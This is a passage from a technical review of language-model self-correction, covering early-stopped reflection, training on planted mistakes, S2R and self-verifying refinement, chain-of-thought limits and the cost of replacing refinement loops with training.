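Cutting off the reflection saves tokens only if the system can detect when the model has reached an answer. Kang and colleagues trained a small, 1.7-billion-parameter model to detect whether each new sentence contained an answer. They trained another model to predict from the question alone whether reflection was likely to correct a mistake. The system stopped Qwen3-8B at its third answer if a correction was likely and at its first if not.

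Across the five benchmarks, this cut the average response by 24.5%, from 15,125 tokens to 11,414, and lowered accuracy from 84.7% to 81.8%. Always stopping at the first answer cut tokens by 29.9% and lowered accuracy by 3.8 points. Other settings ranged from a 12.0% cut in tokens with a loss of about one point in accuracy to a 40.7% cut with a loss of 8.1 points. These cuts are measured in Qwen3-8B's tokens and exclude the computation used by the two small models.

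The 2.9-point loss is close to the 3.5 points that reflection had added for this model, so early stopping removes most of reflection's benefit along with its extra computation. On MATH-500 the error rate rose from 2.6% to 4.0%, a large increase for someone who chose a reasoning model for its reliability. Stopping at the first answer also lowered the AIME 2024 score by 4.2 points, which is odd because reflection had added only 0.4 there. The detector may sometimes have stopped the model before it had a real answer, in which case a better detector would reduce the loss.

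### Mistakes in pretraining data

The idea of teaching a model to correct itself as it writes predates most of today's reasoning models. In August 2024, Ye, Xu and colleagues asked in *Physics of Language Models* why a model that can find its mistake afterwards doesn't fix it immediately. One possible reason is that its training data contains few such corrections, because people delete their mistakes before they publish.

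Ye and colleagues pretrained models on synthetic maths problems written by a program, so that they could control exactly what was in the training data. Each solution defines one quantity after another until it reaches the answer. The typical mistake is to start on a quantity before the values it depends on are known. They inserted such mistakes into the solutions, each followed immediately by a "go back" marker and then the right step. They compared models trained on these solutions with models trained on the same number of tokens of error-free solutions.

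The models trained on problems with at most 15 operations. On problems with 23, their accuracy rose from 78% with error-free training data to 94% when the program inserted a mistake at half of the steps. Hiding the wrong steps from the training loss was unnecessary, since it made little difference and the finished solutions still contained almost no unneeded steps.

With mistakes at 20% of the steps in the training data, accuracy on one set of 23-operation problems rose from 78.3% to 88.3%. The model went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average, but that is easily enough to fix ten problems in a hundred. The gain could therefore have come entirely from these visible corrections rather than from better first attempts, which is roughly how Ye and colleagues explain it. Either way, the model revised its work within one call and wrote little extra text.

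Teaching a model to spot its mistakes took much less training than teaching it to fix them. A small detector added to a model trained on error-free data classified steps as premature or not with 99% accuracy. When the researchers made the model redo the steps the detector flagged, accuracy on the hardest problems rose only from 78% to 80%. The same kind of retry raised accuracy considerably more with a perfect detector, so the real detector's few errors greatly limited the gain.

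Fine-tuning only a small number of added weights on the corrected solutions didn't help much either. Full fine-tuning worked, but took as many tokens as the original pretraining. Ye and colleagues therefore advised developers to put mistakes and corrections into the pretraining data. They also found an easy way to make such data: inserting a later step of the same solution as a fake mistake worked nearly as well as using carefully constructed errors.

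Later work makes that advice look too strict. Self-Distillation Zero used 6,000 examples to teach models to restart wrong answers, and S2R used about half as many. They probably needed so few because ordinary language models have already read text containing corrections, whereas Ye and colleagues started from models that had never seen one. Even models without advertised training in self-correction can sometimes recover from a planted error, so fine-tuning may only have to bring out a skill they already have. *First Try Matters* warns that a model can also learn to imitate corrections without getting better at making them.

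### Training a model to check itself as it writes

In *S2R*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to write a solution, check it, and either stop or try again, all within one response. They built about 3,100 to 4,600 examples for each model from its own sampled answers. Each example has up to four attempts, with more failed attempts for problems that are hard for the model. A check follows each attempt and avoids solving the problem again, for example by putting the answer back into the original equation.

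The fine-tuning loss covers the checks and the last solution but leaves out the failed attempts, so the model isn't trained to produce them. Reinforcement learning comes next. In the version that did best overall, the response gets a reward of +1 if its last solution is right and −1 if it is wrong, however many attempts came before.

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 (%) | Average of seven maths tests (%) |
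|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 51.0 | 35.6 |
| Fine-tuned on reference solutions | 58.0 | 42.1 |
| Fine-tuned on a stronger model's long reasoning | 80.2 | 58.4 |
| S2R, fine-tuning only | 81.6 | 59.3 |
| S2R, with reinforcement learning | 84.4 | 62.4 |
| Qwen's own instruction-tuned version | 83.2 | 59.9 |

Training on self-checks raised the score from 51.0% to 81.6%, but training on the same number of long reasoning examples from another model did almost as well. Almost any good fine-tuning would evidently have improved the untrained model a lot. With Llama 3.1 8B, which started as an ordinary assistant, the fine-tuning stage left the seven-test average almost unchanged, at 36.7% against 36.6%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 40.3%. The main comparison also has no run that uses the same reinforcement learning without the checks.

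Reinforcement learning most clearly improved revision. After fine-tuning, the Qwen model corrected 6.5% of its wrong first attempts and made 2.0% of its right ones wrong. Reinforcement learning changed these rates to 13.6% and 1.0%. If the rates hold for MATH-500, the formula for a refinement loop gives first-attempt accuracies of about 82.0% before reinforcement learning and 82.9% after it. Revision would then have lowered accuracy by 0.4 points before reinforcement learning and raised it by 1.5 points after. On that estimate, about two-thirds of the gain from reinforcement learning came from better revision, the opposite of what Kang and colleagues saw in their two models.

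With S2R, the Qwen model also distributed its attempts more sensibly, averaging about 1.05 on the easiest MATH-500 problems and 2.15 on the hardest. In contrast, the reasoning models that Kang and colleagues studied restated their answers most often on easy problems.

In *ReVISE*, a related method, Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025) made the decision to revise explicit by training a model to end each answer with a marker meaning "stop" or "refine". Llama-3.1-8B scored 33.6% on MATH-500 this way, against 30.8% after fine-tuning on reference solutions and its own correct answers. With a 1-billion-parameter model, they compared three responses to the "refine" marker: keeping the first answer, starting afresh, and continuing from the faulty draft. Continuing gave the best results, so the draft was useful enough to justify the extra tokens.

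### Newer evidence on whether reflection corrects anything

In several 2026 results, reflection made a small difference. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) examined over a million reasoning traces for sudden changes of approach. These changes were rare, didn't become more common with training and seldom raised accuracy, although forcing one when the model was uncertain did help. In *REIN* (2026), a model trained to reflect fixed 82 of 747 wrong drafts and broke 22 of 2,454 right ones. That is a low error rate for revision, but the net gain was 60 answers out of 3,201, or 1.9 percentage points.

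Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE*, go further, arguing that later solutions do more harm than good. They looked at five open models on AIME 2025 and a science test, excluding cases where the first and later solutions were both right. In the remaining cases, later solutions replaced a right answer with a wrong one 13.0% to 21.2% of the time and a wrong answer with a right one 0.9% to 7.1% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with the gain that Kang and colleagues measured for Qwen3-8B on the same AIME problems. One possible explanation is that a model can write a faulty alternative and still give its first answer as the final one.

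In another of their experiments, which may matter more here, they inserted a remark that signalled an early error. Qwen3-8B actually corrected the error 67.1% of the time if it was still on its first solution, but in later solutions it mostly changed the wording and kept the same faulty logic. Useful revision seems to happen mainly before the first answer, and *First Try Matters* doesn't count revisions made there.

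Some revision may not be visible in the response. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) planted errors in the reasoning for grade-school maths problems. Models from the DeepSeek-R1 family still gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases with the error left uncorrected in the text, and explicitly corrected it in fewer than 6%. Part of this might be because the models had memorised answers from a public benchmark. But if models can correct an error without writing the correction, counting stated answers will miss it.

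The finding that reflections mostly confirm the first answer also comes mainly from maths. *AhaPro* (Guo, Qin et al., 2026) tested eleven recent models on 400 rebus puzzles, which use pictures and the placement of characters to represent a word or phrase. Solvers often have to drop one reading of a clue and find another. The models corrected between 3.1% and 22.8% of their wrong first answers, and final accuracy was 0.6 to 11.4 points higher than first-answer accuracy. Qwen 3.8 Max's accuracy rose from 50.0% to 58.4%.

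Five of the eleven models gained more than 3.5 points, which was the highest average gain Kang and colleagues found in maths, but the other six gained 2.8 points or less. The figures cover only the responses where both answers could be compared. In this group, 85.6% of Doubao 2.1 Pro's first answers were right, although it solved only 41.2% of all the puzzles. Some commercial models also showed very little of their reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol's visible reasoning averaged 105 characters per puzzle, so the first answer it showed may not have been the first one it reached.

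Guo and colleagues also found that in 32.7% to 66.9% of the responses where a model pointed out a conflict in its reasoning, no useful revision followed. Models also produced better interpretations and then dropped them. Removing the earlier reasoning made them less likely to stick with a wrong answer, but only slightly more likely to reach the right one. *Re²* (2026) uses a similar idea, training models to abandon an unpromising line of reasoning and start again.

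In image generation, training can improve revision while barely changing the first attempt. *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model that draws an image, inspects it and edits it. On a test of whether images match their descriptions, three rounds of inspection and editing added 2 points before reinforcement learning and 11 points after, mainly because the model had become better at repairs. Checking a picture against its description may be easier than checking a proof, which would make reflection more effective for images.

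*Confident First, Reflective Second* (2026) found the same pattern in questions about videos and gives a reason for it. Suppose training rewards only the final answer, and let f and b again be the chances that reflection fixes a wrong answer and breaks a right one. A right first answer leads to the reward with probability 1 − b, and a wrong one with probability f. Getting the first answer right is therefore worth

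(1 − b) − f = 1 − b − f

If reflection fixes a fraction f of wrong first answers and breaks a fraction b of correct ones, each additional correct first answer adds 1 − f − b correct final answers on average. With f = 0.25 and b = 0.05, that is 0.70. If f rises to 0.80, it falls to 0.15, and rewarding the final answer does little to improve the first. In maths, where reflection fixes few errors, the reward still depends mostly on the first answer, which fits the first-answer gains that Kang and colleagues found after reinforcement learning. As a model gets better at revising, developers who want to drop the revision later have to rely more on rewarding the first answer separately.

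## What training cannot carry over from a refinement loop

Training on self-corrections cannot supply the outside feedback that some refinement loops use, such as a test result, or the extra steps that others need beyond what fits in a single pass. A loop that needs neither has no information that a single pass lacks, so training may be able to replace it.

### Why training can work at all

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, asked how a model can get better by training on its own outputs, since this gives it no new information. Their explanation is that models often judge answers better than they write them. For example, a model can quickly compute the probability it assigns to a given response, but finding its most probable response may take an impractically long search. Training can do some of that search in advance and store the result in the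 weights, a process they call sharpening.

Suppose a model starts a solution with an equation 60% of the time and with a diagram 40% of the time. The equation leads to ten different responses, each with an overall probability of 6%, while the diagram nearly always leads to the same response, which has an overall probability of 36%. If the model always picks its most probable next token, it starts with the equation and produces a 6% response. But if developers sample ten responses, the 36% one is almost certain to be among them, and they can identify it by comparing probabilities. Fine-tuning on that response then makes it more probable. Once its probability is above 50%, picking the most probable token at each step will always produce it.

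This works only if the model already gives its best response a reasonable probability, a condition known as coverage. Huang and colleagues measure it with

C = average over questions x of 1 / p(best response | x)

If the best response has a probability of 10% on half the questions and 0.1% on the other half, C is the average of 1/0.1 and 1/0.001, which is 505, and the hard questions account for almost all of it. In the worst case, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to C and quadruples each time the developers halve the share of questions they allow the model to fail. Because any particular long response has a tiny probability, the theory also has a looser version in which a response close to the best is enough.

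The researchers sampled 50 responses to each question, kept the most probable one and fine-tuned the model on it. This raised the accuracy of Phi-3.5-Mini, a small open model, by 19% on competition maths and 2% on grade-school maths, compared with the original model choosing the most probable token at each step. These gains are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose pairs of model and task where picking the most probable sample had already worked well, and reported the best checkpoint from each run.

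The theory is about reaching the answers the model rates highest, and those answers may be wrong. If the model's most probable program for the dachshund problem leaves the answer in minutes, this kind of sharpening will make the model produce that program more often.

A newer theorem covers voting. Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, train several generators on random resamples of the same worked solutions and let them vote on every token. For solutions of 1,000 tokens and a 5% chance that the guarantee fails, they need 16 generators. They then have the group answer new questions and train one generator on its answers. If the group gets a share ε of solutions wrong, the single generator's error is at most

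5ε + a term that shrinks as the number of new questions grows

With 10,000 original solutions of 1,000 tokens each, about 160,000 new questions are enough to keep the single generator's error within a constant factor of the group's original guarantee. The new questions don't need answers, so they may be easy to collect.

The theorem relies on strong assumptions. Some generator of the chosen type must reproduce every worked solution exactly, the generators must be deterministic, and the new questions must come from the same distribution as the old ones. Training must also find the generator with the fewest errors, which real training can't guarantee. The theorem removes the need to run 16 models side by side, but the single generator still writes solutions of the same length, with no steps removed.

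Unlike parallel sampling, a refinement loop is sequential because each call needs the output of the one before. Huang and colleagues note that their method compresses parallel sampling and that earlier theory rules out compressing sequential computation in the same way.

### Information that appears only after the draft

Suppose users ask for a program that reads dates such as 03/04/2026 from their files. Half of them write the day first and half the month first, but their requests are identical. A model that chooses day-first with probability q is right with probability

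q × 1/2 + (1 − q) × 1/2 = 1/2

whatever q is. In a refinement loop, the program runs against a record whose date the user knows. If the test fails, the model switches the order, and every user has a working program after at most one revision. No training can bring the single pass above 50%, because nothing in the request tells the two groups apart.

In general, the best possible accuracy in a single pass is

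average over questions x of the highest P(y is right | x) over all answers y

If 70% of users write the day first in dates, the model's first answer can be right for at most 70% of users. Training on past corrections can teach the model to choose day-first and reach that limit, but the other 30% of users will still need a revision.

Patel (2026) reports such a limit in *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought*. In one type of puzzle, the model sees equations in which symbols stand for unknown operations, then has to apply a symbol that appears in none of them. The best strategy is to guess subtraction, the most common operation, which is right 20.6% of the time. The trained model scored 18%, so it had learned nearly everything it could.

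Feedback carries over much better when the missing fact is the same for every question. In Experiential Reinforcement Learning, the model learned to cross the FrozenLake grid on its first attempt without being told what the letters meant. This is possible only if the letters keep the same meanings in every puzzle. If the game reassigned them at random each time, the model would have to fall into a hole in each new puzzle to learn which letter marked one.

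A single response can sometimes avoid the problem. The date program could search the file for a date such as 25/04/2026, which shows that the day comes first. The model could also ask the user, but that adds a turn.

Some feedback gives the model no new information, even though it appears to. If the request includes the test, the program and the test together determine the result, so the model could work it out without running anything, provided it can do enough steps before it answers.

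### Steps that depend on one another

Most language models are transformers, which compute each token by passing the text through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all positions in parallel, so the number of layers limits how many calculations can build on one another, however long the question is. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next pass through all the layers. Writing down an intermediate result therefore lets the model continue a calculation that it had no layers left to finish.

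*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) formalizes and proves this argument for transformers with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision. Without written steps, these transformers can solve only problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve. Such circuits can't even tell whether a long string of bits contains an odd number of ones.

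Writing only a few tokens doesn't help, because a circuit could check every possible short text in parallel. With two possible tokens, there are 1,024 texts of ten tokens, but more than 10³⁰ texts of a hundred tokens. A model that can write T tokens can carry out any computation that needs T logic gates, by computing one gate per token.

They also trained small transformers to follow a sequence of rearrangements of five objects, much like following shuffled cups. One group learned to write the arrangement after each move. The other group had the same intermediate arrangements as training targets but could not write them down and read them back. The first group solved the task, while the second mostly scored about 20%, no better than guessing. Training on the steps was no substitute for being able to write them. (The proof that this task needs written steps relies on an unproven but widely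 accepted conjecture about circuits.)

Ordinary language models show a similar pattern on maths. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) compares three models' direct answers, limited to 32 or 64 tokens, with their answers when allowed up to 2,048 tokens of written reasoning. The table gives Qwen2.5-32B's results, with the MATH problems grouped by a rough count of their equations.

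| Accuracy (%) by number of steps | 1 | 2–3 | 4–6 | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, direct | 54.2 | 53.8 | 18.0 | 7.1 |
| GSM8K, with reasoning | 97.9 | 94.8 | 91.5 | 92.9 |
| MATH, direct | 45.5 | 31.0 | 21.7 | 15.4 |
| MATH, with reasoning | 88.3 | 88.4 | 85.1 | 82.7 |

Direct answers get much less accurate as the number of steps rises, while the accuracy of answers with reasoning hardly changes. The last GSM8K column covers only 14 problems, but the trend holds without it. Memorised answers don't explain the gap between direct and reasoned answers, because it stayed at 60 to 65 points for all three models on a version of GSM8K with different names and numbers. On two multiple-choice tests made up mostly of knowledge and science questions, reasoning added less than five points, so a developer could drop it there and lose little accuracy.

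The theorem that inspired the experiment can't directly explain these results, because for the models tested it guarantees failure only on prompts longer than about 10 to the power of 10³⁴ tokens. The two conditions also differ in total computation, and the models had been trained much more on written reasoning than on direct answers. Training for direct answers might narrow the gap, but System 2 distillation, which does this, produced no gain on grade-school maths.

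These limits apply to the length of the response, not the number of calls. A single response with as many tokens as a refinement loop can fit as many dependent steps. To save tokens as well, a developer has to know which ones the calculation needs.

Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts*, fine-tuned models on reasoning they had shortened by deleting parts or having another model rewrite it. In maths, the models became less accurate the further the rewriting departed from the original order of steps. On general knowledge and science questions, heavy rewriting worked at least as well as light editing. Deleting reflective remarks was no better than deleting text without regard to them. When the original reasoning was long, models trained on the shortened version still wrote long responses, so shortening the training text saved less at inference than one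 might expect.

### Searches with no direct route to copy

Even with enough room to write, a model may be unable to learn a procedure from examples. Patel tested this on nine kinds of puzzle from a public competition. For each kind, Patel wrote a program that solves the puzzles, wrote out its steps as reasoning, and used that reasoning to train a small set of weights added to Nemotron-3-Nano, an open model with 30 billion parameters. The test puzzles were new but came from the same generators.

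| Accuracy (%) | Untrained model | Solving program | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman numerals | 95.9 | 100 | about 100 |
| Unit conversion | 74.5 | 100 | about 100 |
| Falling objects | 58.5 | 100 | about 100 |
| Letter-substitution cipher | 30.6 | 100 | about 99 |
| Rules for changing 8 bits | 8.0 | 98.9 | 67.8 |
| Equations, known operation | 28.7 | 95.1 | 83 |
| Equations, unseen operation | 3.7 | 20.6 | 18 |
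| Cryptarithm, known operation | 0.3 | 71 | 1–7 |
| Cryptarithm, unseen operation | 0 | 59 | 2 |

In the cryptarithms, a different symbol replaces each digit, other symbols stand for unknown operations, and in some puzzles the numbers are written backwards. The program can't tell a digit from its symbol, so it guesses some digits, checks them against all the equations, and backtracks when they conflict. Even the program reaches only 71%, because about a quarter of the puzzles have more than one possible answer.

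Patel tried eleven ways of writing this search as text, then reinforcement learning, then training on the model's own successes. Accuracy on puzzles with a known operation never exceeded 7%. The arithmetic in the model's reasoning was correct on 97% to 100% of lines, but its decisions to keep or drop a candidate followed from that arithmetic only 16% to 57% of the time. In one response, the model was looking for a product ending in 4, wrote that 6 × 4 ends in 4, and concluded on the same line that nothing matched. In the training examples, that conclusion had always appeared where it was true, and the model had learned to write the phrase without making the comparison.

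In a refinement loop, ordinary software can check each attempt and keep a list of failures. A model that does the whole search in one response has to do both itself. In one of the written versions, 69% of the responses repeated an earlier attempt.

Patel argues that the model fails because no step-by-step route to the answer exists for it to imitate. A program using only steps that never require a guess could solve just 1 of 659 puzzles. Patel also retrained the model with prompts that included the key matching symbols to digits. Accuracy rose from 3% to 57% with the full key, but only to 5% with half of it.

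The full-key result is unsurprising because the key removes most of the difficulty. The half-key result is better evidence. With five of the ten digits known, at most 120 assignments remain, compared with 3.6 million when none are known, so accuracy should have risen much more if the size of the search were the only problem. But the test used only 42 puzzles, so it could have missed a modest improvement.

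### How far the search result generalises

Three other open models, with 3 to 21 billion parameters, also failed, scoring 1% to 4% after the same training. Without that training, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 5% of 20 puzzles, and a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model ran out of tokens on all of them. But Patel fine-tuned none of the largest models, trained each of the others once, and capped every response at 7,680 tokens. The strongest current models might do much better with a higher token limit.

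The title of the paper is also broader than its evidence. The model did learn to search for the rule that changes one string of eight bits into another, a search it could already carry out some of the time. Training on reasoning that Patel wrote by hand left accuracy at about 5%, because that reasoning tended to jump to the right rule without showing how to find it. Training on the model's own successful responses raised accuracy from 52.6% to 67.8% over two rounds, and the share of responses that ran out of tokens fell from 18.6% to 0.2%.

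This fits the coverage condition. The model already solved many of the bit puzzles when self-training began, but the untrained model solved only 0.3% of the cryptarithms. Reinforcement learning therefore had almost no correct cryptarithm solutions to reward, although a ranking of candidate solutions put the right one in the top eight for 71% of those puzzles.

The competition's winners avoided the search by computing in advance which digits and operations could produce each pattern of repeated symbols. They trained their model to memorise the resulting list of 4,205 patterns, so it only had to recall a few candidates and check them. With a similar list for the bit puzzles, they scored 92% over all nine tasks, compared with about 85% for Patel. They could do this because the test puzzles came from known generators with a manageable number of patterns, which is seldom true of the questions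 people ask a general assistant.

### Slips, plans and unfamiliar problems

Training can remove a recurring local slip, such as failing to convert an answer from minutes, but choosing the wrong approach is harder to train away. In the bit puzzles, Patel traced 28 wrong output bits to their causes and found no errors in copying or calculation. In 21 cases the model had chosen the wrong rule although a simple one would have worked, and the other seven needed a more complex rule. Accuracy was 88% when the rule used one input, 76% with two and 50% with three. Lifted State Policy Optimization had a similar weakness, matching reflection on average but struggling with problems that needed a different plan.

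Refinement loops, too, often fail to change the plan, as in the runs by Rance and colleagues that got stuck among a few answers. A developer loses little by replacing such a loop with training, but loses more by replacing one that brings in a different model or a tool that can suggest another approach.

Unfamiliar problems are a more general difficulty. In experiments by Song and colleagues, most of the benefit of critiques carried over to familiar puzzles, but much less carried over to maths problems from a different collection. Kim and colleagues found that self-distillation could even make a model worse at unfamiliar maths.

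A loop with an outside check depends much less on what the model has practised. A software test can expose a bug in a program unlike anything in the training data. The model still has to understand and fix the bug, but it doesn't have to anticipate it.

### Which limits better training could move

Missing information limits any single pass, however capable the model is. The number of dependent steps a pass can carry out is also limited in principle, but that limit depends on the number of layers and the length of the response. Developers can raise it with a deeper model or a longer response, though either requires more compute per query.

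The difficulties with search, plans and unfamiliar problems are less fixed, since better examples or more varied practice might overcome them. Low coverage results partly from how developers collect those examples. Huang and colleagues prove that, for a simple class of models, reinforcement learning that deliberately explores new responses can avoid the dependence on coverage altogether. Real language models don't satisfy the proof's assumptions, but in Experiential Reinforcement Learning, feedback similarly helped the model find its first successes in Sokoban.

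The same approach might not work for cryptarithms. Developers could show the model the key during training, collect its correct solutions and then train it to write them without the key. But those solutions would assign digits to symbols for no visible reason, so the model would probably learn to guess. The training examples would have to include a search for the key that the model can carry out itself.

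## When training pays for itself, and when to refine only some answers

A developer who trains a model to do without a refinement loop pays for the training once and then saves a little on every query. Let T be the cost of the extra training and s the cost saved per query. The break-even volume is

N = T / s

with both costs in the same unit, such as dollars or hours of GPU time (GPUs are the chips that run most language models). The formula assumes that the single pass is as good as the loop it replaces. Lifted State Policy Optimization (LSPO) roughly meets that condition on average accuracy, and Zhuang and colleagues report what it cost to train and how fast it answers.

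### The sum for LSPO

One training run on Qwen3.5-27B took 2,983 GPU-hours, which is about 15 and a half days on eight Nvidia A100s. Reflection then needed 15.18 seconds and 1,705 output tokens per query, while LSPO needed 10.93 seconds and 1,265 tokens. The saving is 4.25 seconds and 440 tokens. If each query had one GPU to itself, the break-even volume would be

N = 2,983 × 3,600 / 4.25 ≈ 2.5 million queries

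A developer who was going to run GRPO anyway would count only the 597 GPU-hours that LSPO needs beyond GRPO's 2,386, which lowers the figure to about 0.5 million. This lower figure is right only if the model that reflected was GRPO-trained, which Zhuang and colleagues leave unclear. If it was the untrained model, the loop needed no training and all 2,983 of LSPO's GPU-hours count.

They also list 358 GPU-hours of pilot runs, and including these would raise the 2.5 million figure to 2.8 million. The pilot hours are 12% of the main run for every method in the comparison, so they are probably an estimate.

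### Latency and GPU time

Latency measures how long one user waits, which can differ greatly from the GPU time a query uses. To write a token, a GPU has to read the model's weights from memory. It can then calculate the next token for many queries in little extra time, so providers serve queries in batches. If a GPU serves 32 queries at once with the same latency, each query accounts for 1/32 of its time. The saving per query shrinks to 0.13 GPU-seconds, and the break-even volume grows to about 81 million queries.

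The break-even estimate could also be too high. LSPO's latency implies about 116 tokens a second. At two bytes per weight, a 27-billion-parameter model takes up 54 gigabytes. An A100 reads about 2,000 gigabytes a second, so if it reads all the weights for each token, it can generate at most 37 tokens a second for a single query. The test must have used several GPUs per query, faster chips, compressed weights or a method that generates several tokens each time the weights are read. If eight A100s worked on each query, the saving would be 34 GPU-seconds per query, and training would break even after about 0.3 million queries.

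Token prices avoid some of this guesswork because they already reflect how many queries a provider fits on a GPU. *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (Faisal, Devanbu and Ahmed, 2026) quotes $0.97 per million output tokens for Gemma-4-31B, a model of similar size. At that price, 440 tokens cost $0.00043. If renting a GPU costs $2 an hour, the training costs about $6,000 and pays for itself after 14 million queries.

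| Assumption about serving | Break-even, all training counted | Break-even, only the cost beyond GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Eight GPUs per query | 0.3 million | 0.06 million |
| One GPU per query | 2.5 million | 0.5 million |
| Token price | 14 million | 2.8 million |
| 32 queries per GPU | 81 million | 16 million |

The estimates within each column differ by a factor of more than 250, even though they all use the same training run and measured latency. A developer should therefore measure the saving on their own servers, under normal load, before deciding. The token-price row leaves out the cost of reprocessing earlier text during reflection. Including it would bring break-even somewhat closer.

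### A new base model restarts the count

Each new model has to be trained separately. When Zhuang and colleagues applied LSPO to a second model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, it took another 2,410 GPU-hours. A developer who switches to a new base model every six months has about 180 days to break even. That requires about 77,000 queries a day if the break-even point is 14 million queries, or about 440,000 a day if it is 81 million. The developer can use a refinement loop with the new model on the first day, though the prompts may need some adjustment.

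The saving also depends on how often the refinement loop would have run. If the developer could get the same quality by refining only a quarter of the answers, training would save roughly a quarter as much per query, and the break-even volume would be four times as high. So it makes sense to check whether every answer needs refining before paying for training.

### Refining only the doubtful answers

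Take the earlier model that gets 90% of its drafts right. Revision fixes 25% of its wrong answers and breaks 5% of its right ones, so refining everything lowers accuracy to 88%. Now add a check that flags a share d of the wrong answers and a share e of the right ones, and refine only the flagged answers. With a, f and b as before,

new accuracy = a + (1 − a) × d × f − a × e × b

Suppose the check flags 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. If 10 out of 100 answers are wrong, it flags 6 wrong answers and 9 right ones. An answer takes 300 tokens, and a round of feedback and revision adds 500.

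| Policy | Answers fixed | Answers broken | Accuracy (%) | Tokens written per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never refine | 0 | 0 | 90.0 | 300 |
| Always refine | 2.5 | 4.5 | 88.0 | 800 |
| Refine flagged answers | 1.5 | 0.45 | 91.05 | 375 |

Selective refinement wins here even with a fairly poor check, which misses four in ten wrong answers and mostly flags right ones. To beat never refining, the check only has to be at least 1.8 times as likely to flag a wrong answer as a right one (4.5/2.5). The result is less secure if revision is most likely to break the right answers that look doubtful. In this example, the gain disappears if revision breaks more than 17% of them.

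For a weaker model, refining only the flagged answers mostly reduces computation. If the model starts at 60% accuracy, refining every answer raises accuracy to 67.0%, while refining only the flagged ones raises it to 65.7% with 30% as much refining.

The check could be a software test or a separate scoring model. Zhuang and colleagues suggest using LSPO for the first answer and falling back on a search when that answer's energy score is high. The score could work moderately well for this, since it ranks right answers above wrong ones more often than not. Running the scorer would add a little computation to every query, and nobody has yet tested the combination.

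### Self-Verifying Refinement

*SVR* (Chen, Lin and Wang, 2026) trains the model to check its own solutions. After each solution, the model adds a verdict (correct, incorrect or unsure) and a confidence between 0 and 1. The system returns the answer if the verdict is "correct", the confidence is at least 0.85 and the response did not run out of tokens. Otherwise the model tries again, for up to ten turns. If the model called its answer correct but with low confidence, the next prompt tells it to rework the step most likely to be wrong. If it called the answer incorrect or was unsure, the prompt tells it to find the error.

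Training uses GRPO on runs of exactly three turns, with no early stopping, so that the model also practises the turns that an early stop would have skipped. The reward covers the answers and the self-assessments. Let c be the stated confidence and y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The part for self-assessment is

0.5 × [1 − (c − y)²] − 0.8c (if it calls a wrong answer correct) + 0.2 (if it calls a wrong answer incorrect) + 0.3c (if it calls a right answer correct)

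A "correct" verdict with confidence 0.9 gets a reward of about 0.77 if the answer is right and −0.63 if it is wrong. The squared term alone would reward the model most for stating its true chance of being right, but the other terms shift the best confidence. For a "correct" verdict whose true chance of being right is p, the reward is highest at a stated confidence of 2.1p − 0.8. A model that followed this incentive exactly would state 0.85 when its true chance was about 79%, so the threshold is looser than the stated confidence suggests.

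Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B separately on GSM8K, on competition maths and on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. They tested the models on seven sets of problems. The table compares letting the models stop based on their self-assessment with making them take a fixed number of turns on every question.

| Accuracy (%) | Average of seven tests | Countdown | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
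|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 turn | 44.9 | 66.7 | 79.8 | 57.8 |
| 2 turns | 40.5 | 69.2 | 68.2 | 45.2 |
| 3 turns | 41.5 | 70.0 | 71.9 | 49.4 |
| 4 turns | 41.8 | 72.0 | 70.5 | 52.4 |
| 5 turns | 42.4 | 70.6 | 73.2 | 52.8 |
| 6 turns | 41.5 | 71.8 | 72.1 | 51.8 |
| 7 turns | 43.1 | 73.4 | 72.6 | 55.4 |
| 8 turns | 44.3 | 74.1 | 72.3 | 51.2 |
| 9 turns | 43.9 | 74.9 | 74.1 | 53.8 |
| 10 turns | 45.0 | 74.2 | 73.6 | 57.0 |
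| Stop by self-assessment | 56.3 | 83.9 | 81.3 | 67.6 |

Using ten turns on every question scored almost the same as using one, while stopping based on the model's self-assessment scored 11 points higher and took 2.99 turns on average. On GSM8K, the model found the right answer at least once in ten turns on 92.5% of the questions, but its tenth answer was right on only 73.6%. Much of the benefit of stopping therefore comes from keeping right answers that a later turn would have replaced.

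The fixed-turn rows are a weak baseline, though. Each new prompt includes only the beginning of the previous solution, cut at 640 characters for GSM8K and 900 for competition maths. The final answer comes at the end, so it gets cut from long solutions. The model may then have to restate an answer that is missing from its prompt, which probably explains part of the 11.6-point fall on GSM8K when a second turn is required.

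Murphy is a fairer comparison because it is the best rival multi-turn method that gets no outside feedback at inference. It averaged 48.8% after ten turns, still 7.5 points below Self-Verifying Refinement. Voting is a harder baseline, which most loops had failed to beat. Five votes from a GRPO-trained model scored 52.9% with about as many tokens as Self-Verifying Refinement, and ten votes scored 56.4% with twice as many. Self-Verifying Refinement scored 55.1% and 55.5% in two more training runs, so its lead over five votes isn't just the result of one lucky run.

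The method still processed about 8,600 tokens per question, counting input and output, nearly five times as many as one GRPO answer. The number rose with difficulty, from about 1,000 on GSM8K to 24,000 on the 2026 AIME. Training for the loop again did little for the first answer, which scored 44.9%, compared with 47.1% for a version trained for only one turn.

### Confidently wrong answers

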